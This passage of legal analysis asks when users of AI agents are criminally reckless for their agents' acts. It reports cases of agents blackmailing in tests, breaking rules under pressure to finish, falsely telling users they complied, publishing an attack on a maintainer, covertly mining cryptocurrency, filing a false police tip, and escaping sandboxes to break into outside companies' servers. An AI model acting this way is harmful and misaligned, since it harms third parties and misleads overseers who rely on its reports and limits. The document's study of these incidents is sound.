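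The answer could matter a great deal to users of agents, because the falsity of an email is a circumstance. On the prosecution's view, a user who knew of any risk that an agent's emails might contain an error would be reckless about their falsity, however careful the user was and however useful the emails were. Almost everyone who lets an agent write emails knows of such a risk. That seems too harsh. The Law Commission's draft code of 1989, on which Lord Bingham based his wording, is better read as requiring that the risk be unreasonable to take for both circumstances and results.

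The Code's final requirement is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act, which means comparing the defendant with other people. If most small sellers leave their agents running overnight with the same access, it is difficult to call one seller's doing so a gross deviation. Common practice is not a complete defence, since a whole trade can be careless, but a jury is more likely to convict a seller who did something others in the trade avoid, such as turning off a safeguard that was on by default.

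### How specific the foreseen risk must be

Many people who use agents know that agents sometimes break rules, but few expect their own agent to use a leaked password to enter a competitor's account. Whether the seller was aware of "the risk" depends on how specifically the law describes that risk.

Gervais and Nay argue that a fairly general awareness of risk is enough. They locate the culpable choice in the decision to deploy a system, and say that releasing a powerful system into a high-risk setting without adequate safeguards may be reckless "even if no one foresaw the precise harm". They argue that as evidence accumulates about how persistently agents pursue goals, people who deploy them will find it harder to say that they were unaware of the danger. How the agent causes the harm should not matter much, because the user leaves the choice of method to the agent.

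Ordinary criminal law supports this view, because it seldom requires a defendant to foresee the details. In *R v Savage* (1991), a woman threw beer over her husband's former girlfriend, and the glass left her hand and cut the victim. The House of Lords held that a defendant could be guilty of unlawful wounding without foreseeing a wound, as long as they foresaw some physical harm, however minor. The Criminal Damage Act supports the same view for property, because recklessness about damage to "any such property" does not require the defendant to have had a particular item in mind.

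The opposing argument is that describing the risk very generally would leave little of the awareness requirement. Every employer knows that employees sometimes steal, but nobody would call an employer reckless about each theft. If knowing that agents sometimes break rules were enough, a user who had read one newspaper article about it would have the guilty mind for criminal damage, threats and manslaughter, while a user who had read nothing would be innocent. The law would then punish people for using an agent while knowing this general fact.

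The wording of the tests also supports this side. The Code refers to a risk of "the material element", which means an element of the offence charged, and *R v G* refers to the result and the circumstance in question. A risk that an agent will break rules is much broader than either, since it includes ignoring a word limit or posting in the wrong marketplace category, neither of which is a crime.

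*People v. Knoller*, a California case that Just Security discusses, shows how much can depend on how broadly or narrowly a risk is described. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large, powerful dogs. She had heard that the dogs had killed livestock, and people had advised her to muzzle and train them. In about 30 incidents, the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs. Knoller admitted she was not strong enough to hold them. She kept walking them unmuzzled through her apartment building, and they killed a neighbour.

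Knoller was charged with second-degree murder based on implied malice, a more serious form of fault than ordinary recklessness. The courts disagreed about what she had to know. The trial judge thought she must have known of a high probability of death, while the Court of Appeal thought it was enough that she consciously disregarded a risk of serious injury. The California Supreme Court rejected both views and held that she must have been aware that her conduct endangered another person's life. It did not ask whether she had foreseen which neighbour the dogs would attack, or where.

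The case against Knoller was strong because she knew about these two dogs in particular. General knowledge that dogs bite would have proved very little. Even detailed knowledge does not guarantee a conviction. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, although prosecutors alleged that the company's executives had known about the design flaw and put savings first.

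Krook sets out an argument that users cannot be held responsible for what their agents do because they cannot predict it. This goes too far as an answer to a charge of recklessness. Someone who fires a gun into the air in a crowded street cannot predict where the bullet will land, and that is part of what makes firing it reckless. Unpredictability helps the user only if it kept them from recognising that harm of the relevant kind might happen.

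The better view is that the user must have foreseen the kind of harm or circumstance that the offence describes, but need not have foreseen how it would come about. On this view, a seller charged with recklessly damaging property must have been aware that the agent might somehow damage other people's property. Section 2.03 of the Code makes a similar distinction for causation.

Coco reports a related disagreement over what users of military AI must know. Some would require an advanced understanding of how the system works, while others would ask only what effects users expected in the setting where they used it. The second approach seems fairer to ordinary users, who do not know how a language model works but can understand that a program with access to their email may send messages they would not have written. The access a user grants also limits what they are likely to have foreseen. The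 seller who connected an email account is much more likely to have thought of misleading emails than of a break-in.

Knowing in general that agents sometimes break rules can still count, but often only as knowledge of a very small risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a seller believes agents break some rule in one task out of 100, and that one in 50 of those breaches involves getting into somebody else's account. The seller then knows of a 1 in 5,000 risk that tonight's task will involve a break-in, which an American court would probably not call substantial. If the seller knows that the same agent tried a stranger's password last week, the known risk is far higher. How often agents do such things, and how much users can be taken to know about it, are questions of evidence.

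### The investor example

An example from the Law Commission combines several of these difficulties. A company lets an autonomous system write to investors, and the system learns to make false claims about the company's investment products. No human checks the messages before they go out, so no employee knows about the false claims.

The offence in section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 requires knowledge or recklessness about the statement's falsity. It also requires an intention to induce somebody to enter into certain agreements, or recklessness about whether the statement may do so. This second requirement would be fairly easy to prove here, because the company was using the system to win investors. The Law Commission assumes for the sake of the example that the company "made" the statements. Nobody knew that they were false, so the prosecution would have to rely on recklessness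 about falsity.

The Law Commission thinks it may be difficult to show that the company was reckless, partly because the company was unaware of any particular statement. The company also might not have foreseen the risk that the system would start lying, because the system was autonomous and adapted to what it learned. Or it might have foreseen the risk but considered it so unlikely that running the system did not seem unreasonable, especially given how developers had built and trained it.

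The company's lack of awareness of particular statements seems the least persuasive of these reasons. It is a good answer to a charge that requires knowledge, but recklessness does not require the company to have read the messages. Lord Bingham's test includes a risk that a circumstance "will exist", which can cover statements not yet written. If staff realised on Monday that the system might lie to investors that week, they were already aware of the relevant risk.

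The company has a much stronger defence if nobody foresaw the risk, which depends on the facts. If staff tested the system on 500 practice letters before launch and found three invented figures, they would have known that it could make false statements, though perhaps not that it would learn to make them on purpose. Section 89 applies to false statements whether the system invents them by accident or because they increase sales, so on the view of specificity above, the test results would be enough to show awareness. A company that tested the system thoroughly and found no errors would be in a much better position.

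*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on how to measure what companies know, gives a comparable example. A company puts a self-driving car on snowy roads after validating the car's vision system only in sunshine, even though simulations of winter showed a high error rate. The paper classifies this as reckless because the company consciously disregards a known limitation. The investor case would be just as clear if the company had validated its system only on routine questions about opening hours and then let it describe investment products.

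The remaining possibility is that the company thought lies were highly unlikely. The number of letters the system sends then matters, because even if a lie is very unlikely in any one letter, at least one lie may be close to certain across a whole campaign.

### One task or a thousand

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of committing a particular offence each time it does a task. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it does 1,000 of them without committing the offence is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The chance that it commits the offence at least once is therefore about 63%.

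| Number of independent tasks | Chance of at least one offence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | About 10% |
| 1,000 | About 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% |

Most people would call the risk of an offence in one task small, but if a user runs 1,000 tasks, at least one offence is more likely than not. Neither *R v G* nor the Code specifies whether the jury should consider the risk from a single task or from all of them together.

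There is a good case for considering only the risk of the single task. A charge concerns a particular event, such as the damage the agent did in its 412th task, and the risk was 0.1% when the user started that task. Criminal law usually treats driving this way. A country's car journeys are together certain to kill people, but nobody thinks a careful driver is reckless for making one more.

The case for looking at the whole deployment is stronger if the user made only one decision. A user who starts 1,000 tasks at once performs one act with a 63% risk, while a user who starts one task every evening for almost three years makes 1,000 decisions, each with a small risk. Courts already consider the defendant's state of mind at the time of the act, so it seems natural to measure the risk of that act too. Oddly, a user could then reduce the relevant risk by starting the same tasks separately, though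 a court would probably treat a standing arrangement as one decision if the user had planned it as one.

The benefits of a deployment add up along with its risks, so considering all the tasks together does not necessarily make it harder to justify. If the value of one task justifies a 0.1% chance of an offence, the value of 1,000 tasks may justify an average of one offence. The size of the deployment has more effect on what precautions are reasonable. Suppose an offence costs its victim £5,000, and a safeguard costing £300 to set up would prevent nine offences in ten. For one task with a 0.1% chance of an offence, the safeguard would save an average of £4.50, so a user could reasonably do without it. For 1,000 such tasks, it would save an average of £4,500. A user who refused to spend the £300 would then be taking an unjustified risk, even though each task looked safe.

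The reason for taking a risk matters as well as the cost of avoiding it. A court is unlikely to accept that a business may knowingly risk crimes against other people as long as its profits exceed their losses. A benefit to people other than the user carries more weight. A charity that uses agents to find hospital beds for emergency patients has a better reason to accept some risk of a misleading email than a shop that wants to outrank its competitor.

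The user of 10,000 agents is practically certain that at least one offence will occur. Under the Code, practical certainty of a result ordinarily counts as knowledge, so even a careful user on this scale would be a knowing offender. But a firm that builds hundreds of tall buildings is also practically certain that some workers will be hurt, and nobody would convict it of knowingly injuring them for that alone. The firm is certain only about the total, and it may have taken every reasonable precaution against each injury.

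The calculation also assumes that the risk in each task is independent, which is doubtful for copies of the same software. Suppose instead that a version of the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that makes it commit the offence every time. The risk for a single task is still 0.1%, but the chance that 1,000 tasks produce any offence is also 0.1%, and if the flaw exists, they produce 1,000 offences. The user would then have far more reason to check the results of the first few tasks before starting the rest. Once the user learns of one offence, the original figure is out of date, and starting another task is a new act, done with much more knowledge of the risk.

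### Offences for which recklessness is enough

Proof of recklessness leads to a conviction only if the offence allows it.

| Offence | Is recklessness enough? | What the defendant must be reckless about, or what else the offence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal damage (England) | Yes | Damage to somebody else's property |
| Reckless endangerment (Model Penal Code) | Yes | Danger of death or serious injury |
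| Second-degree manslaughter (New York) | Yes | Another person's death |
| Threats (United States) | Enough under the Constitution, but a statute may require more | Whether others will take the words as a threat of violence |
| False statements to investors (section 89) | Yes | Whether the statement is false |
| Theft (England) | No | Dishonesty and an intention to deprive the owner permanently |
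| Fraud by false representation (England) | No | Dishonesty, an intention to gain or cause loss, and knowledge that the statement is or might be false |
| Wire fraud (US federal law) | Generally no | Intent to defraud, which some courts infer from reckless indifference to the truth |

New York's jury instruction on manslaughter, reprinted in Law of Self Defense's *NY CJI2d 125.15 Manslaughter in the Second Degree (Reckless Homicide)*, also covers a defendant who merely "contributes to" a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death. That wording could matter when a developer's mistakes and a user's carelessness together cause a death.

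In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech requires prosecutors in threat cases to prove that the speaker was at least reckless about how others would take the words. The Court was thinking of people who know what they have written. A user whose agent threatens a rival may never have seen the message, so a prosecutor would have to show that the user was aware of a substantial risk that the agent would send something threatening.

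English fraud is closer to a recklessness offence than it appears in the table, because the knowledge element is met if the defendant knows that a statement "might be" untrue. A user who lets an agent make sales claims, aware that some may be false, could satisfy that element. The prosecution would still have to prove dishonesty, and a user who honestly expected the agent to stick to the facts is not dishonest merely because a mistake was possible.

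Unlike the other offences, endangerment offences do not require anyone to be hurt. Section 211.2 of the Code, which Gervais and Nay cite, applies to anyone who recklessly does something that puts or may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. A landlord who let an unreliable agent control the gas boilers in a block of flats, aware that it might disable a safety valve, could be guilty even if an engineer noticed in time. The prosecutor would not have to trace an injury back through the agent's decisions. English law has no general offence of this kind, although the Criminal Damage Act has an aggravated offence of damaging property while reckless about endangering life. South Australia has an offence of endangering life or creating a risk of serious harm. None of these offences covers purely financial harm, and the proposals to create wider offences for AI are a matter for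 legislatures.

### The seller who had doubts

In the shop case, a charge of criminal damage may not be available, even though it sounds the most suitable. In English law the offence covers only tangible property, and deleting listings does not physically damage the computer that stores them. A prosecutor would have to turn to the hacking statutes, which have their own rules about reckless damage to computers. Theft and fraud require more than recklessness, and offences of endangering life would not apply because nobody's life was in danger.

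If an offence of recklessness applies, the result depends on what the seller was thinking that night. Suppose the seller had read that agents sometimes behave badly but had used this one for a year without trouble. The seller was then aware of a vague and probably small risk, and leaving the agent to improve a ranking was not a gross deviation from what other sellers do. A conviction would be unlikely in an American state that follows the Code, and difficult in England unless the seller had ignored some easy precaution.

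Suppose the agent had logged in to a supplier's account without permission the month before, and the seller had found out, apologised to the supplier and changed nothing. The seller then knew that this agent would use other people's accounts to get a job done. This time the target was different and the agent did more damage, but the seller had still foreseen this kind of harm if they realised that an agent inside an account might also change or delete things. The seller ran that risk again with the same access because they wanted to be first by Friday, which is a poor reason for taking it.

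The hardest case is a seller who saw the agent break smaller rules, such as by copying a competitor's photographs or posting a review it had written itself. These incidents show that the agent put the ranking ahead of the rules, and a prosecutor would say that anyone could see worse would follow. The defence would answer that copying a photograph is very different from breaking into an account, and that the seller had worried only about complaints from the marketplace. If the jury thinks that may be true, the seller was reckless about the photographs and reviews but not about the break-in.

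## What users can be expected to know about agents' behaviour

Whether the seller was aware of a risk is a question of fact, and some of the evidence is public. Researchers publish tests of how often agents break rules, companies report incidents, and newspapers cover both. A prosecutor could use this material to show what a reasonable person in the seller's position would have known, which matters for negligence, but would find it harder to use it to show what this seller actually knew, as recklessness requires.

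*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for new legal infrastructure for AI agents, argues that published incidents put harm of this kind within what a deployer "knows or ought to know". That phrase does not separate what a deployer actually knows from what a deployer should know. The same passage describes agents as acting in ways their deployers cannot foresee. Both claims can be true if a deployer can foresee the kind of harm but not the particular act.

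### Tests of how agents behave

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's "agentic misalignment" study of June 2025. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts in invented companies. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic later summarised other scenarios as involving corporate espionage and murder.

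The study is weak evidence about the shop case. The researchers designed the scenarios to leave the models few harmless ways to achieve their goals, and those models are now old. In addition, Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model acts on its own motivation against the user's instructions, whereas the seller's agent was pursuing the seller's goal.

Later tests give agents an ordinary job and measure whether they break rules to get it done. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets. In some versions of each task, the agent was told to achieve the outcome, while in others it was only rewarded for doing so. The rate at which models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most models had rates of 25%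 or more.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, published a larger test in November 2026. They built seven imaginary organisations with staff directories, internal documents and work tools, and wrote 97 scenarios in which an agent could fully complete its task only by breaking a rule. In one, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. The researchers varied where the agent would find the rule, and whether the software told it to keep going until it had finished. These are the average rates at which 12 models broke the rule:

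| Where the rule appeared | No pressure to finish | Told to keep going |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's own instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents under pressure to finish broke a rule stated in a document, the rule had already appeared on their screen in 98.3% of cases. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. One agent recorded an approval that nobody had given, then filed a regulatory return without the finance chief's signature.

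These figures would help a prosecutor, but every scenario with a rule made the agent choose between the rule and finishing the job, so 43.6% is not the chance that an agent will break a rule in ordinary use. The seller's agent, by contrast, could have improved the shop's ranking lawfully, though perhaps not by Friday. The researchers also tested only openly available models, not proprietary ones such as Claude or GPT, and used the same agent software for all of them. Most of the rules were workplace procedures, and breaking them would often not be a crime.

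*Business Arena* (2026) is closer to the shop case because its agents run businesses in a simulated marketplace and are fined for trading without the required approvals. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had no penalised violations. MiniMax M2.5, a weaker model, averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 violations.

Few experiments test compliance with an actual law. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) had 11 models choose images for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. Half of the 200 images were in the public domain and half were under copyright. Each file included a notice of its status, and a lawful choice was always available. With neutral instructions, agents chose copyrighted images about as often as untrained people did. When the instructions mentioned copyright, people avoided infringement much better than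 agents did. Openly available models did worse when the user was in a hurry or told them not to worry about licences. The newest models tested dated from December 2025, and using a stock photograph without a licence is usually a civil matter rather than a criminal one.

Many agents will break rules to finish a job, but how often they do so depends heavily on the model and the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro was among the less compliant models in *Business Arena*, yet Lee and colleagues placed it in their low-violation group, with a violation rate of 5.7% for rules in documents when it was under no pressure to finish. A court should therefore be wary of an expert witness who testifies only that agents in general break rules. It would need evidence of how the seller's model behaves when doing similar work, and evidence that the seller knew of that behaviour.

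### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, rejected the change because an AI agent had evidently written it. The software engineer Willison (2026) reported that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

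The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh's account on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the operator's statement. The operator had set up the agent, named MJ Rathbun, as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and gave it little guidance. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After hearing about the criticism, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days.

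A file describing the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down or let people intimidate it. The file also included instructions not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines were added.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had written it. Even on the victim's own estimates, a prosecutor who had to prove intention would probably lose. (Defamation is mainly a civil wrong in England and the United States, so this post might not have led to a prosecution anyway.) Recklessness would be a more realistic allegation. The personality file made a hostile reply more likely, but a court would have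 to establish who wrote which lines and whether the operator realised what they might lead to.

The operator's statement is also weak evidence for either side, because nobody can cross-examine an anonymous author. In one place it reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", where the operator presumably meant "did not tell". The agent's logs and the operator's messages would be much more useful.

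### Alibaba's mining agent

In an incident with no outside victim, researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba were training an AI agent with trial-and-error methods when a firewall alerted them to suspicious traffic from their own servers. They first suspected an ordinary security problem, then matched the traffic to the agent's actions. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, though its tasks required neither.

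The case is evidence that an agent can do something unlawful with no visible relation to its task. It is weaker evidence of what an ordinary user should expect, because the agent was still in training, a stage that users of a finished product never see. If the seller had read about the case, they might reasonably have thought that developers would fix such problems before releasing the product.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

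Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes Claude models exploiting software flaws, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and getting around restrictions on data or web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and performing them on random web pages when it came across a form for tips about an unsolved murder. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. On 18 July it wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic thinks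 the model was only producing example text and was not trying to mislead anyone.

Anthropic discovered only on 28 September that its model had submitted a false tip 72 days earlier. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam in the site's records after Anthropic told them about it in October. The police never acted on it. If a company that specialises in AI took ten weeks to notice what its own agent had done, a court should be slow to assume that a shopkeeper knew what an agent was doing each night.

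The other cases resemble the break-in more closely. When Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis, it found a flaw on a university's server and used it to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". It considered the cases much less serious than those in its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests.

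Anyone who has read the report since 9 October 2026 knows that an agent from a leading developer may use access it found by chance to finish a harmless task. But a prosecutor could not use the report against a seller who started the agent in August.

### Warnings from developers

Developers also publish warnings, though often in documents that few users read. One such document is the system card, in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what it found. Claude Mythos Preview was available only to selected customers. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that Anthropic urged customers in one early-access programme not to run the model without monitoring. In a separate risk report from April 2026, Anthropic said it had observed a "willingness to perform misaligned actions" in order to complete tasks.

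Terms of service commonly tell customers to check an AI product's output and make them responsible for how they use it. Such a clause may determine who pays for damage, but a contract cannot make a customer guilty of a crime. The clause is relevant to guilt only as evidence that the customer received a warning, though most people accept terms without reading them.

The wording and placement of a warning affect its value as evidence. A line on page nine saying that AI can make mistakes gives the seller very little warning about hacking. A message that appears when the seller connects an email account, and says that the agent may send emails without asking, is much better evidence that the seller thought about unwanted emails. The evidence would be stronger still if the seller had to choose between allowing this and requiring approval. Anthropic describes running Claude Code without any permission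 prompts as unsafe in most situations. That warning is closer to the email message than to the line on page nine, at least for users who saw it before switching the prompts off.

### Proving what one user knew

Under section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, a jury in an English court does not have to conclude that a defendant foresaw a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of what the defendant did. The jury must consider all the evidence and draw whatever inferences seem proper. Proof that most people would have foreseen a break-in can therefore support a finding that the seller foresaw it, but does not require that finding.

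The US Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a civil case about prison officials who allegedly ignored the danger of an attack on a prisoner. The Court borrowed its test from criminal recklessness, so the prisoner had to show that the officials actually knew of a substantial risk. Courts could infer that knowledge from how obvious the risk was. Evidence that the risk was long-standing and well documented could also be enough if the circumstances suggested that the official had been exposed to the information. The official could still argue that they had not known.

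A prosecutor can now easily prove that agents' behaviour has been documented, but will usually have more trouble showing that the user was exposed to the documentation. Browser history, a newsletter subscription or a message to a friend about the Philadelphia tip could help. Even then, the jury would have to consider what the user took from the article. Someone who reads that an AI company has found a problem and is fixing it may be reassured.

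A hobbyist who sells handmade lamps and installed an agent last week could have read about these risks in general news outlets. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reported in February 2026 that a Claude model had sent emails without permission. A long *Bloomberg Businessweek* feature in September, which Fitzgerald (2026) recommended to readers in *Welcome to the Age of AI Crime and Punishment*, mentions agents committing crimes without specific human instruction. This coverage does not prove that the hobbyist had seen either article. Without more evidence, a jury could probably find that the hobbyist should have been more careful, but not that they were aware of the risk of a break-in.

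It is easier to connect a software engineer to the evidence about agents' behaviour. In June 2026, after two days with Fable 5, Willison (2026) wrote in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* that it would use almost any trick it knew to reach its goal. The task was to fix an unwanted scrollbar in Willison's own software, so this showed resourcefulness but no disregard for other people's property. If an engineer had posted a similar remark in a work chat before giving an agent a rival's web address, a prosecutor would want the jury to see it.

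Expertise makes a user more likely to have been aware of a risk, but it can also help the defence, because an informed user may have a more accurate idea of the risk's size. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual outputs from the model). Suppose an engineer knew this figure and expected a task to need 40 outputs. If the outputs were independent, the chance of any such attempt would be below 0.4%, and most attempts would not be crimes. The engineer could honestly have regarded the risk as very small, and with better reason than a hobbyist who had never considered it.

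The strongest evidence of what a user knew is their own agent's past behaviour. A seller who has seen their agent use a supplier's password knows that it might do so again, even if they have read nothing about agents. The operator of MJ Rathbun was in a comparable position after the agent attacked Shambaugh. If it had attacked another programmer during the following six days, the operator could hardly have claimed that the possibility had never occurred to them. But knowing that the agent had published hostile posts would do little to prove that the operator foresaw hacking.

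An agent's past misbehaviour bears on what a user knew only if the user found out about it, and the agent's own reports may hide it. Lee and colleagues examined final reports from runs in which an agent had broken a rule under pressure to finish. For one of Google's models, Gemma 4 26B, 12 of 20 reports falsely stated that the agent had complied. A user who reads a report like that each morning may have sincere and detailed reasons to trust an agent that has been breaking rules for months. The user would find it harder to rely on those reports after learning that they were unreliable.

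A rule that makes a seller who reads system cards easier to convict than one who avoids the news is less troubling than it looks, because the careful reader can take sensible precautions, which make the remaining risk easier to justify. A seller who avoids the subject because they already suspect what they would find may also be wilfully blind. Krook would go further and make users strictly liable for "common knowledge risks", so that a prosecutor would not have to prove what the individual user knew.

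### Whether safer models make an offence less foreseeable

Some of the behaviour that alarmed people in 2025 has become rarer. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards stopped blackmailing people in Anthropic's tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives destructive-action rates of 18–25% for Mythos Preview in one programming test, against 40–48% for the earlier Opus 4.6. If the seller chose a model because it had done well in tests, the defence could argue that the seller had considered the risk and reasonably believed it was low.

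That argument has limits. Models may behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. According to the system card for Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, the model had often recognised the blackmail scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations. A model that does well on tests for one kind of misconduct may also still commit another. Haiku 4.5 sent the false murder tip, and Mythos Preview ran commands on the university's server despite its lower rate of destructive actions.

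A lower risk helps the user more under the Model Penal Code, which requires a substantial risk, than in England, where a small risk can be enough. Users may also give safer models more access and leave them unsupervised for longer. A seller who would never have connected an older agent to a payment card may connect a newer one, which increases the possible harm even if each mistake is less likely.

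Switching to a better model may matter most for a user whose agent has already misbehaved. Suppose the seller's agent used a supplier's account in March, and the seller switched to a new model in June because its developer reported far fewer violations. If the new agent breaks into the rival's account in July, the March incident is still evidence that the seller knew agents could do this, but switching models is evidence that they thought they had dealt with the problem. The seller's position would be much worse if they had switched to a cheaper model that they knew broke more rules.

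## The 2026 AI break-ins under hacking law

In 2026 four leading AI developers disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into outside organisations' computers. A person who did the same by hand would very probably have committed a crime. The developers were the users of these agents, since they had set the tasks and supplied the access. They have also published a good deal about what their staff knew at the time, so the incidents are an unusually good test of the mental elements in hacking law.

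### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents entered Hugging Face's systems while taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet.

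The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck found ways onto the internet to look for answers, and some reasoned that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In its recorded reasoning, one agent described what they were doing as "arguably unauthorized".

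Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to go near Hugging Face, but the technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that staff had seen warning signs:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through a shared software service and getting internet access it was not supposed to have.
- On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
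- On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and removed the shared login.
- On 7 July, the tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July response did not yet understand how the agents had been communicating. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

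### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The task was again to break into a machine and find a flag. Anthropic had told Claude that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the machines connected. According to Anthropic, neither company knew this until late July.

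The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model recognised that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by late September, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

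Google's incidents also involved Irregular. The test used a fictional company whose name accidentally matched a real internet domain. In May, Gemini entered the protected systems of three real companies, which it treated as authorised targets, and stopped once it determined that they were real. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google found no damage. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the incidents at the end of July but did not think they required public disclosure. Google confirmed them only in September.

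Meta has published less. On 5 August it said that one of its models had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" during cybersecurity testing, in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had given the model internet access.

On these accounts, OpenAI would find it hardest to deny that its staff were aware of a risk. Some of them knew that agents had already got past the controls, although they may have believed the July repairs had solved the problem. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, thought their agents could not reach anybody outside the test.

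### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

The basic offence under the CFAA is intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. Section 1030(a)(5) adds three offences of causing damage.

| Offence | What the defendant must do, and with what state of mind | State of mind about the damage |
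|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command | Intention |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation | Recklessness |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation | None, but the access must cause both damage and loss |

The statute defines damage to include any impairment of the integrity or availability of data, so deleting a rival's listings counts as damage, although it would not be criminal damage in England.

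Under the reckless-damage offence in (a)(5)(B), recklessness is enough for the damage, but the prosecutor must first prove that the defendant intentionally accessed somebody's computer without authorisation. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's alert to clients, argues that a company may be reckless if it disables a capable model's safeguards, sets it to exploit software and leaves it some outside connection. That may well be right about the damage, but the alert gives no convincing account of how a prosecutor would prove intentional unauthorised access. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a commentator's blog post, says "There's no such thing as negligently hacking someone", and applies the point to all the variants aimed at carelessness.

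Cohen and colleagues rely on two cases. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student had released a program that copied itself between computers and unintentionally crashed many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction because the statute then required intent only for the access. The decision helps a prosecutor who can prove intentional access but not intentional damage. The prosecutor must still prove that the access was intentional, as it was in Morris's case, since he had written his program to get into other people's computers, partly by guessing passwords. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, the carmaker had allegedly damaged a customer's car with a software update. Porsche had chosen to send the update, whether or not it expected any damage.

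OpenAI intended its agents to break into software that it had supplied, so the access it intended was authorised. That intention makes the incident look incriminating, but it does not show that OpenAI also intended them to break into anyone else's systems.

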